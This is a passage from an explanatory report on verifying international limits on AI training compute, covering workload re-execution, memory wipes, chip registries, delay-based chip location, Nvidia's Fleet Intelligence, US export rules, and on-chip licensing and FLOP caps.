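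Exact replay of training is untested. The software for the backward pass often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, but Cankaya notes that reproducible versions exist and that developers of frontier models already prefer them.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle make the sealed facility unnecessary, because they let an operator convince a verifier that a particular model produced a particular output without showing anyone the weights. However, the proofs are slow to produce. The zkLLM system needed 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and sources disagree about what that time covers. Ong and colleagues take it as the time for each token, so an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days, plus 23 days for another part of the procedure. Cankaya takes it as the time for a single pass over 2,048 tokens.

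Cankaya's reading makes the method far more practical, although the proof would still take nearly 5,000 times as long as the pass itself on an A100 at full speed. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs for the same assurance, if the computation needed per proof keeps rising as slowly as it has for smaller models.

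These proofs also work with whole numbers, so they don't exactly reproduce an AI chip's rounding. Building exact rounding into them is an open problem, and Cankaya treats the proofs as a backup plan until they mature.

### Leaving no room in memory

Memory challenges address work that an operator never recorded. The memory test by Monfared and colleagues was one such challenge and covered most of a single GPU's memory. A memory wipe extends this to a whole machine, including its drives. If the machine returns, before a tight deadline, randomly chosen pieces of the data meant to fill it, it has no room for anything else.

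samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes experiments at the engineering company Amodo Design. Sending in enough data to fill a full rack would take two to three hours, so the machine calculates the data itself from a short seed. The calculation is a long chain of hashes, designed so that a cheater who had deleted a piece could not recalculate it before the deadline.

The team first wiped a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, overwriting an attached drive and more than 1,900 MB of the computer's 2 GB of memory. They then measured how fast a server with H200 GPUs could produce the data for overwriting, and estimated from this that wiping a GB200 tray, a newer and larger machine, would take 43 minutes without its drives and over 24 hours with them. Drives are the bottleneck because they slow down during long writes. A 1 TB test drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 MB per second averaged about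 160 MB per second.

Wiping only the working memory once a day would therefore take about 3% of the machine's time, and wiping everything once a month would take about the same. Hidden work could still run between wipes, but each wipe would destroy the results unless they had already left the site or were somewhere the wipe doesn't reach. A hidden training run would have to start again after each wipe.

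The wipe has to cover every connected machine at once, or data could be moved to a machine that isn't being wiped. The team hopes to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped. If this applies to each tray, a site with 2,500 trays could keep up to about 2.7 TB, enough for many copies of the 140 GB model. Timing answers across a network is also an unsolved problem, since Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can tell one server's memory from another's.

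### MIRI's reference design

Cankaya's draft combines these methods into a complete system for rival states. Network taps record the traffic, the sealed facility reruns samples, and memory challenges are optional. Guards, cameras and sensors watch for tampering and hidden transmissions. The system should fit existing data centres, use parts already on the market and take weeks or months to deploy.

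The system should cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These figures are targets, since nobody has built the system. For 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each, or $3 billion in total, they would be $300 million and $30 million. As a rough comparison, Cankaya and colleagues budgeted about €22.5 million for the hard drives in a gateway at a site of that size, which is well within the $300 million target but would use up most of the $30 million one.

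Cankaya doesn't try to make cheating impossible. The argument is that a state that stays in an agreement while breaking it has to remain hidden, and computer scientists call such a party a "covert adversary". Cheating doesn't pay for it if

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If a state would lose ten times as much from exposure as it hopes to gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter it. The risk also grows over time. If the chance of detection is 10% each month, and the months are independent, the chance over a year is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. A state could practise in secret on a copy of the system, but it would still have to get past every safeguard on each real attempt.

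This is a good reason to accept imperfect monitoring, but how good depends on the stakes. A moderate chance of being caught might not deter a government that believed one hidden project would give it a decisive lead before anyone could respond.

### False alarms and attribution

The formula also holds only if being caught has consequences, which is doubtful if nobody can tell cheating from a malfunction. A mismatch might come from a hidden job, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. If it checked three million a day and one honest record in a million failed, there would be more than 1,000 false alarms a year.

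A verifier who treated each of these as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. But if both sides got used to dismissing them, a cheater could pass off a violation as a malfunction. Cankaya raises this objection in the draft and proposes extensive testing beforehand to learn which faults are common. The two sides would also agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end in a finding of either error or intent. It is not yet settled what these investigations would involve.

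Exact replay would help explain some mismatches. If a fault in the sealed facility caused the mismatch, a second rerun should pass. If the fault happened during the original work, every rerun will fail, and the verifier will need other evidence.

Even after proving a violation, the verifier may not know whether the cloud provider, its customer or a government behind them was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers and governments to report violations on their own computers or territory. If one of them should have noticed a violation but didn't report it, the verifier could treat that as a sign of complicity.

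### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues would not rely on re-execution alone. Their six layers are:

| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Untrusted suppliers, and flaws that nobody can fix after manufacture |
| Network taps | Data that the chips exchange | Methods to interpret the data are not ready |
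| Physical sensors, with re-execution | Power use and similar readings, and reruns of declared work | Fabricated records, and unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A secret project may involve few people, all of them loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other parties can't easily check the findings |

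The three technical layers need much more research, and the first could be very expensive to repair. For example, if four million H100s had a security flaw, replacing them would cost about $120 billion. The layers that rely on people could start sooner.

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as "largely independent", so that several together would reinforce one another. How much they do depends heavily on how independent they are. Suppose each of the six layers has a 50% chance of missing a violation. If all six are independent, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. If the three technical layers always fail together, and so do the three based on people, but the two groups are independent of each other, the chance is 25%.

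The technical layers share some weaknesses. The power-meter limit that Kimpson and colleagues calculated holds only if something else, such as re-execution, confirms the declared work. The network taps in MIRI's design also depend on re-execution, so an operator who could fool the reruns would weaken both layers. Both layers also start from the operator's declarations and need a secure place to analyse secret data. Even Kimpson and colleagues' check for undeclared work failed when its reference recordings were incomplete.

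The other three layers also overlap. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence from informants all depend on what insiders know and are willing to tell. A small and loyal team would defeat all of these, though intercepted messages might still expose it.

The two groups overlap much less with each other. A hidden flaw in a chip doesn't stop an engineer from reporting a secret project, and a team's loyalty doesn't reduce the electricity that training uses. The real figure in the example is therefore probably between 1.6% and 25%. A verifier who can use only two layers should take one from each group, even if two technical layers would look more precise.

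## Knowing which chips exist and where they are

The three technical layers work only on chips or buildings the verifier already knows about. A probe has to go around a particular cable, and a tap has to go on a particular link. The inspectors Shavit proposes would draw their random sample from a list of chips, so they could never pick a chip that wasn't on it. Whistleblowers or spies might reveal a secret site, and a verifier can also track chips from the factory.

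A few missing chips don't matter, but about 2,900 missing H100s would, because they could reach the EU's threshold in 100 days. A tenth as many would be enough to reach the limit in MIRI's treaty proposal. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, so 2,900 would be about 0.015% of the total.

### What a chip registry would record

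A chip registry is a list of all chips above a certain performance, with the owner and location of each. Shavit wanted governments to track ownership in this way, and Ansari rates registries as feasible in the near term. A useful registry would follow each chip from the factory to its disposal:

| Stage | What the registry would record | Who could confirm it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacture and packaging | Model, serial number and a public key that matches the secret key in the chip | The chipmaker and the packaging company |
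| Sale and export | Buyer, destination and any export licence | The seller and customs |
| Installation | Data centre, server and date | The operator and inspectors |
| Resale or move | New owner and location | Both parties |
| Repair | The replacement, and what happened to the old chip | The manufacturer |
| Disposal | Proof of destruction | A recycler or inspector |

Packaging, where a factory mounts the finished chip together with its memory, is a convenient place to start the list. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, and that Epoch AI uses Taiwanese customs records to estimate where the chips end up. Disposal is easier to overlook, but a chip that its owner has written off may still work.

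The registry then has to balance:

chips made = chips installed + chips in stock or transit + chips destroyed + chips missing

Inspectors could check whether a site still has its listed chips without seeing every one. If 1% were missing, 300 random checks would very probably find at least one missing chip. Electricity bills are a rougher check. Ten thousand B200s draw about 12 megawatts at full power, so if a site that lists that many uses much less, some of its chips are either idle or somewhere else.

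Malaysia may soon have part of such a registry. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A registry records where a chip should be. To check remotely where it is, a verifier can measure how long the chip takes to answer a message:

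1. A server in a known place sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the round-trip time on its own clock.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time / 2

If the signal travels through fibre, an answer after 1 millisecond therefore means the chip is within about 100 km of the server. A cautious verifier would allow 150 km, because radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light does in fibre.

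The response time gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance. Cables take detours, switches add delay and the chip needs time to sign, so the true distance is usually much shorter. An operator can also make a chip look farther away by delaying its answer, but nobody can make a signal travel faster than light. A quick answer is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow answer is weak evidence of where the chip is, and a missing one is ambiguous because the chip may be broken, switched off or in a building without an internet connection.

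For export controls, a loose limit is often enough. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 12 milliseconds can be at most 1,800 km away, even by the cautious figure. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is more than 1,900 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be in mainland China. A chip in a data centre just across the border in Malaysia should easily answer in time. For a chip in northern Vietnam, close to the Chinese border, the verifier would need a nearby server and a much faster answer.

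The delay shows how far away the answering device is, but not which device it is. Without the signature, any computer near the server could answer for a chip that was somewhere else. The method therefore needs an attested chip identity, and it fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key.

In May 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* described a plan for such checks from Bill Foster, a physicist and Democratic congressman from Illinois. Technical experts told Reuters that the plan was feasible, and two sources said that Google's parent company, Alphabet, already tracked its TPUs in a similar way to protect them from theft.

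### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, its tool for keeping track of its chips, in December 2025, mainly to help data centres manage their equipment. It became generally available in May 2026. Before that release, TRT World reported that the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia's technical description of the released version doesn't mention delays. It says customers can view their chips grouped by the physical or cloud location where they were enrolled.

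The customer installs a small program on each host to read data from the chips and send it to Nvidia's cloud service. The data includes power, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth and hardware errors. The service also checks the chips' attestation reports, daily or on demand, but only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. It monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, without attestation. Blackwell chips made up about half of the peak computing power of all AI chips sold by mid-2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), so the service could not verify the identity of the chips that made up roughly the other half.

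The tool was voluntary at first. Jacobs thought it unlikely to stop smuggling, since operators could decline to install it (*Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). Nvidia has since made it compulsory for some customers. Early in November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They are to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips when the US Commerce Department audits them. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers after delivery.

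Nvidia's announcement gave neither a date for the requirement nor the exact method for checking location in an audit, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. Honest customers may readily accept the requirement. In Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), an executive at a reseller with a base in Malaysia said the reseller would adopt the tool if this helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

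Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI estimates the world total in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power rather than the number of chips, so the comparison is rough. It assumes that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation. Fleet Intelligence would cover 0.6% of the computing power in operation if each covered GPU were an H100, or 1.6% if each were worth 2.5 H100s, which is about right for a Blackwell chip.

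The current share is probably lower, because the world's stock is growing quickly. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found that the total computing power of AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, total sales would have reached about 48 million H100-equivalents by the end of November, and the tool would cover between 0.2% and 0.5%. The tool doesn't cover other companies' chips, such as the roughly 800,000 TPUs that Google's partner Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You).

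Even if the tool covered every chip, neither a chip's location nor its attestation report would reveal anything about its workload. Fleet Intelligence collects some of the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to recognise training, so Nvidia could perhaps add a classifier to detect it. However, a hostile operator could forge the readings.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for tracking the location or monitoring the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard.

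The strength of the requirement depends on which mechanisms the Commerce Department accepts. According to Infobae (2026), which relies largely on reporting by MIT Technology Review, the bill allows inspections, sworn statements by companies, or signals that chips send when they connect. Sworn statements would add little difficulty for smugglers, who already have to lie. Signals are the hardest to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September that they were also the cheapest.

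Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and it is now close to becoming law. By 11 November 2026, the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported. Eastland's unnamed sources said that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to keep it in the final version. Both chambers still have to pass that version, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

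The chip industry has opposed the bill. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unfeasible. But Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with a "yes, of course we can do it", though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's account to some extent, since a company is unlikely to require a tool it considers unworkable. It is less clear whether the tool would work if a customer tried to deceive it.

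According to TRT World, China's cybersecurity regulator has also objected, asking Nvidia whether such features could give the United States a way into secure systems. Nvidia firmly denies that they could. The bill would not provide a way to disable a diverted chip, although Foster plans to propose operating licences for chips next year.

The Act is about smuggling and applies only to chips that leave the United States, which leaves a large gap if it is used for wider monitoring. 何 reports Epoch AI's estimate that the country has acquired 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026. Export tracking would therefore miss most of the world's AI compute even if it worked perfectly.

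### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies can use advanced chips without importing them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how, as the United States tightened its export controls, data centres in countries neighbouring China bought advanced chips and rented them to Chinese customers. A location check would not detect this, because the chips are where they are supposed to be.

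The Commerce Department addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use them to provide more than a certain amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose parent company is from one of these countries. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

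The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for about 16,000 units, and

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s.

At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take 39 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and almost 13 months to reach 10^25. The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a customer who rents from several unrelated ones may be able to use more in total.

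The rule also covers chips already in place if a data centre later starts to rent them to such customers. Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The public can comment until 19 January, and the department may still change the rule.

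The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The department used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and it had supported a bill to give itself authority over such rentals. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that the House passed this bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. Another measure in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, also has provisions on remote access. Nvidia now says it will apply the rule worldwide and supports legislation to back it.

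The rule restricts who may rent the chips and how many, whether the customer trains a model or runs a chatbot.

### How many chips are out of reach

Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China vary widely. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate of about 140,000 advanced chips in 2024. This would have been about 10% of China's capacity for training AI, though higher estimates go up to 40%. Trade statistics also suggest a large flow. In 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* describes this gap as consistent with smuggling, but it isn't proof. At $30,000 each, $3 billion would buy 100,000 H100s.

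Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) summarises an indictment in which US prosecutors allege that one company bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and that about $510 million of equipment went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. No court has tested these claims yet. Annual registry updates would reveal such a diversion far too late.

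If 140,000 chips were smuggled in one year, as estimated, and they were comparable to H100s, someone who gathered 2% of them in one place could reach the EU's threshold in 100 days. Smuggling therefore matters for a limit on training runs even if, as Nvidia says, the known diversion is insignificant compared with the capacity China already has.

Chips sold before any rule takes effect are a much larger group, since they include the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, today's chips will make up 38% of all computing power after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three. But they won't become slower, and until they break down or their owners discard them, they could still support thousands of training runs of the size discussed here. Inspectors could count the chips in known data centres and add them to a registry, but chips that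 changed hands privately are harder to trace.

Chinese-made accelerators are outside US authority. According to figures from the research company IDC in Mediafax's *SUA au încercat să oprească avansul tehnologic al Chinei* (2026), the Chinese market took in about 2.0 million AI accelerators in the first half of 2026. Nvidia delivered 678,000 of them and Huawei 572,000. Huawei and the four other Chinese makers that IDC lists supplied about 47% of the total, or some 940,000 chips.

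Many of these chips are weaker than Nvidia's. 何 reports Epoch AI's estimate that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, with Nvidia chips in China included in both figures. Because Epoch AI's counts rely on Taiwanese packaging, chips made entirely in China are probably the hardest for it to count. The United States cannot legally compel Huawei to put trackers in its chips, so a verifier would need China to agree to a registry of its own, or would have to rely on satellite images, power use and intelligence.

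### Customer records at cloud providers

Cloud providers' customer records can fill part of these gaps, because a provider knows its own chips whatever their age or maker. Records of who rented which chips, and for how long, cover old A100s and TPUs as well as new Blackwell chips. They also show who is using a chip, which location data can't.

A few companies keep most of these records. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But they use much of it themselves, and that use has no customer to record. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind alone uses almost half of Google's computing power.

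The remote-access rule makes customer records more important for everyone else. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the department expects chip suppliers to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before the sale. The data centre's customers may be several companies removed from the person using the chips.

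CNBC's sources say Nvidia told customers it would not sell to anyone who rents more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. This limit is much looser than the new rule. A provider with 10,000 H100s could rent out 5,000 of them under Nvidia's limit, but the new rule would require a licence for more than 750. Both limits depend on providers being honest about who their customers are, and neither affects a company that runs smuggled chips in its own building.

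## Stopping work through the chip

A registry can show that a chip is missing, and signal delays can show roughly where it went, but neither can stop anyone from using it. A control inside the chip could, wherever it is. One possibility is a kill command, a message that makes the chip stop working. Another is a usage licence, a signed message that lets the chip run for a limited time or amount of work.

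A kill command has to reach the chip, so a smuggler can block it by keeping the chip offline. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to shielded, disconnected chips in unknown places. A chip that requires a usage licence stops by default, and the owner has to keep obtaining new licences to keep it running. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the pedal a train driver must hold down to keep the train moving.

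| | Kill command | Usage licence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What stops the chip | A message arrives | No new licence arrives |
| Effect of cutting the connection | The chip keeps running | The chip stops when its licence runs out |
| Speed | Immediate | Up to the full length of the licence |
| If the authority disappears | Chips keep running | Chips stop |

A licence works without a network because the chip checks the signature and counts down the allowance. The licence can arrive by any route, including on a storage drive that someone carries into the building, so researchers call the method "offline licensing". O'Gara and colleagues note that Intel already does something similar for commercial reasons, selling customers licences that unlock extra functions in processors they own.

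### Licensing through firmware

Earlier reports had proposed offline licensing in outline. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, turned it into a detailed design, deliberately the simplest one that chipmakers could add to existing chips with a firmware update. Each licence is a small file containing the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles. A regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip then works as follows:

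1. **Secure boot.** At start-up, the chip checks that its firmware has the manufacturer's signature. It also refuses older firmware versions, which would lack the licensing code.
2. **Signature check.** The chip looks in its memory for a licence and checks the regulator's signature. The licence must name this chip and have a higher number than any licence the chip has used before.
3. **Allowance.** If the licence is valid, the chip permanently records its number and adds the cycles to a meter. If there is no valid licence, the chip reports an error and refuses to compute.
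4. **Countdown.** The meter falls as the chip's clock ticks.
5. **Halt.** At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

The chip's identity prevents an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the licence number prevents anyone from using it twice. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and their count closely tracks how long the chip is in use. A chip probably also has several clocks, which it could compare to detect tampering.

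The regulator would decide who gets licences, since a chipmaker might hesitate to refuse its own customers. The chipmaker could still deliver the licences through its existing servers. If inspectors found chips missing from a data centre, the regulator could stop issuing licences for those chips, and a smuggler would have to apply under false pretences to keep the chips running.

According to Nvidia's public documentation, the H100 has secure boot and protection against older firmware. Petrie therefore estimated in 2024 that a working prototype of such a licence would take about three months, a sturdier version six months, and deployment up to a year. Two years later, Ansari still rated these licences as needing research and development. The delay may be due more to incentives than to engineering, because only the chipmaker can sign the firmware.

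Petrie accepts that the firmware design is vulnerable to physical attacks, but expects these to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. A flaw in the firmware could be worse, because if the chipmaker signed and released a faulty version, chips that never received the fix could run without licences indefinitely.

### Thousands of locks in one chip

Petrie's 2025 design removes this single point of failure by spreading the lock over the whole chip. The chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each with its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. To renew it:

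1. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licensing authority.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance.
4. The allowance falls by one with each operation the block performs, and at zero the block stops working.

Each block also does a simple but necessary job for the chip, such as adding numbers or routing data. If some blocks stop, the chip's results are wrong. An attacker would therefore have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie argues that this design reverses the usual advantage of attackers in computer security, who usually need to succeed only once.

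The blocks would take up very little of the chip. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors with the rest of the block included. For 10,000 blocks, that makes

10,000 × 40,000 = 4 × 10^8 transistors,

about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Designers could also mix several types of block, including some that use no cryptography at all, so that a single mathematical breakthrough would not open every lock.

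This design has not yet been built. Petrie mainly considers an attack by a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion that aims to unlock more than 10,000 chips. A state that openly attacks its own chips would be harder to defend against, especially if it helped design or manufacture them. Inspectors would have to check the layout and take apart sample chips to confirm that the blocks were there and that no computation could bypass them.

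The chip also has to send its random numbers outside the data centre. Petrie estimates about 10 kB of data per renewal, though 10,000 blocks with 128-bit numbers would send 160 kB per chip. The owner of an isolated data centre might worry that the chip was using these numbers to leak secrets, since encrypted data looks the same as random numbers.

### How long a licence should last

A short licence lets a regulator stop a chip quickly but requires frequent renewals. The table shows this trade-off for the example site, with 10,000 chips running at 40% utilisation and a clock speed of 1.7 GHz. It assumes the worst case, in which the regulator decides to stop the site just after renewing every licence.

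| Licence length | Clock cycles | FLOP the site can still perform | Renewals per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | 2.7 × 10^16 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 55 |
| 30 days | 4.4 × 10^15 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 333 |
| 6.8 days (the example in Petrie's 2024 paper) | 10^15 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1,470 |
| One day | 1.5 × 10^14 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 10,000 |

With 30-day licences, the site could complete an entire training run at the EU's threshold after the regulator refused to renew. With one-day licences, it would reach only about a third of MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the renewal dates were spread evenly, the average delay would be half as long, and a run that needed all the chips at once would stall sooner.

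At a connected site, software could handle most renewals, and a server can easily produce 10,000 signatures a day. The 2025 design needs far more signatures because every block gets its own licence. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 10 billion signatures for each daily renewal, or about 116,000 per second. That rate would probably strain the hardened devices that usually guard signing keys.

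Offline sites would have more trouble getting licences. Under the 2024 design, a regulator could issue several in advance, but each one would let the site run longer after the regulator refused to issue more. Under the 2025 design, someone would have to carry the random numbers out and the licences back in for every renewal. A site that lost power would also need new licences before it could restart, because the blocks' allowances return to zero.

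Existing chips may not have enough memory to record daily licences. Petrie suggests recording used licences in memory that the chip can write only once, but perhaps only tens or hundreds of bits are free. At one bit per licence, five years of daily licences would take about 1,800 bits, while monthly ones would take 60. Alternatively, the chip could request a new authorisation with a fresh random number each time, so it would need no permanent record.

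Owners could get around even short licences by leaving some chips idle and stockpiling their licences, which would let those chips run after the regulator stops issuing new ones. Petrie proposes requiring an attestation that a chip has used its old licences before it gets more.

O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question how much work each licence should allow. A licence lasting a few days looks like a reasonable compromise for a regulator worried about a sudden emergency, since it also leaves time to repair a failed connection. A six-month licence would be short enough to make stolen chips lose most of their resale value, but would expire far too late to interrupt a training run.

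### What a chip-level stop can single out

Petrie's firmware design can only stop the whole chip. This makes it simpler than the restriction on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some of its gaming GPUs in 2021, which had to recognise mining workloads. But refusing a licence stops every job on the chip, including any hospital image analysis or safety test.

A licence could instead limit one of the chip's resources. O'Gara and colleagues describe several that a chip could meter, and explain that it could slow down or block just that resource when the allowance ran out:

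| What the licence limits | Work it would affect | Work it would largely spare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic circuits | Training and inference alike | Work with little arithmetic |
| Links between chips | Training and inference spread over many chips | Jobs that fit on one chip |
| Transfers to and from the host | Loading data and saving the progress of a training run | Jobs that stay on the chip |
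| Clock cycles or energy | Everything | Nothing |

None of these limits separates training from inference. Limiting the links comes closest to restricting only large training runs, but large models also need the links to answer customers. Slowing chips instead of halting them might leave enough capacity for essential services, though a patient developer could continue training at the lower speed.

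Stopping one workload is harder still. The regulator would have to know which chips were running it and refuse to renew their licences. But the operator could then move the job to chips that still had valid licences. The refusals would stop the job only if they left too few licensed chips to run it.

For future work, Petrie suggests licences that allow only approved workloads or particular model weights. Licensing particular weights might separate training from inference, because training changes the weights at every step, and they would soon no longer match the approved ones. But someone would have to work out how thousands of tiny circuits, each handling a small part of the data, could recognise a model.

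A halt at the chip is reversible. The chip works normally again once it receives a valid licence, and a developer who regularly saves a training run would lose only the progress since the last save. This is a pause by the usual definition, although customers of an interrupted service might see little difference from a shutdown.

### FLOP caps

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a set amount of compute. One part is a tamper-proof FLOP cap, hardware that counts a chip's operations and stops the chip when the count reaches a limit. The counter could be built into the chip or added later as a secure module.

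A cap on each chip's total computation is a poor way to limit the size of a training run. To keep a cluster of 100,000 chips below 10^25 FLOP, each chip could perform only 10^20 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, a chip would reach this cap in less than three days, even if it only answered customers' questions. If the cap were high enough for ordinary use, the cluster could far exceed 10^25 FLOP.

The cap therefore has to apply to the model rather than the chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues adopt an idea from the flexHEG proposals, in which the guarantee processor beside each chip attaches a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much computation produced that result. The next processor adds its own chip's computation and passes the receipt on. The final weights come with a total for the whole run, and the processors can stop a run that is about to exceed its limit.

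Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might still split a large run into pieces that each stay under the cap. Receipts should help if the pieces end up in the same set of weights, because their totals would be added together. It is less clear whether receipts would help when one model trains on text written by another, since text is easily separated from its receipt. They suggest adding limits on cluster size or a central licence server that could track all the pieces.

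One member of the team works for the campaign group PauseAI. The paper's summary says that credible mechanisms already exist, but its own comparison is more cautious. It says FLOP caps depend on flexHEG, which needs several years of research, and it rates firmware licensing low for tamper resistance. The team also wants an expert panel to revise the cap regularly as algorithms improve.

Licences have an advantage over caps in an emergency because the regulator can stop work by not renewing them, and nobody has to choose the right FLOP limit in advance. Caps would be more useful for a permanent rule that allows ordinary work and blocks only the largest runs, but this version also needs the most new hardware.

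### Stolen keys and accidental shutdowns

Any licensing scheme concentrates power in the keys that sign the licences. A thief who obtained them could issue unlimited licences for every chip that accepted them. Both of Petrie's papers therefore suggest dividing the power to sign among several parties. If there are n keys and a licence needs k signatures, then

- a thief has to steal k keys, and
- n − k + 1 key holders can block every licence by refusing to sign.

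If six parties each hold a key and the chips need four signatures to keep running, a thief must steal four keys, but any three holders can stop all the chips by refusing to sign. Requiring more signatures makes theft harder and obstruction easier. Easy obstruction may be acceptable or even desirable for a treaty meant to prevent dangerous training, but it would be much less acceptable to a company whose business depends on three foreign governments continuing to sign.

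Using a different key for each batch of chips would limit the damage if a key were stolen. In the 2025 design, the public key used to check licences is part of the circuit, so nobody can secretly replace it, but nobody can repair the affected chips after a theft either. The keys in the firmware design can be replaced, but anyone who stole the chipmaker's signing key, or bribed an employee with access to it, could produce firmware that ignored licences.

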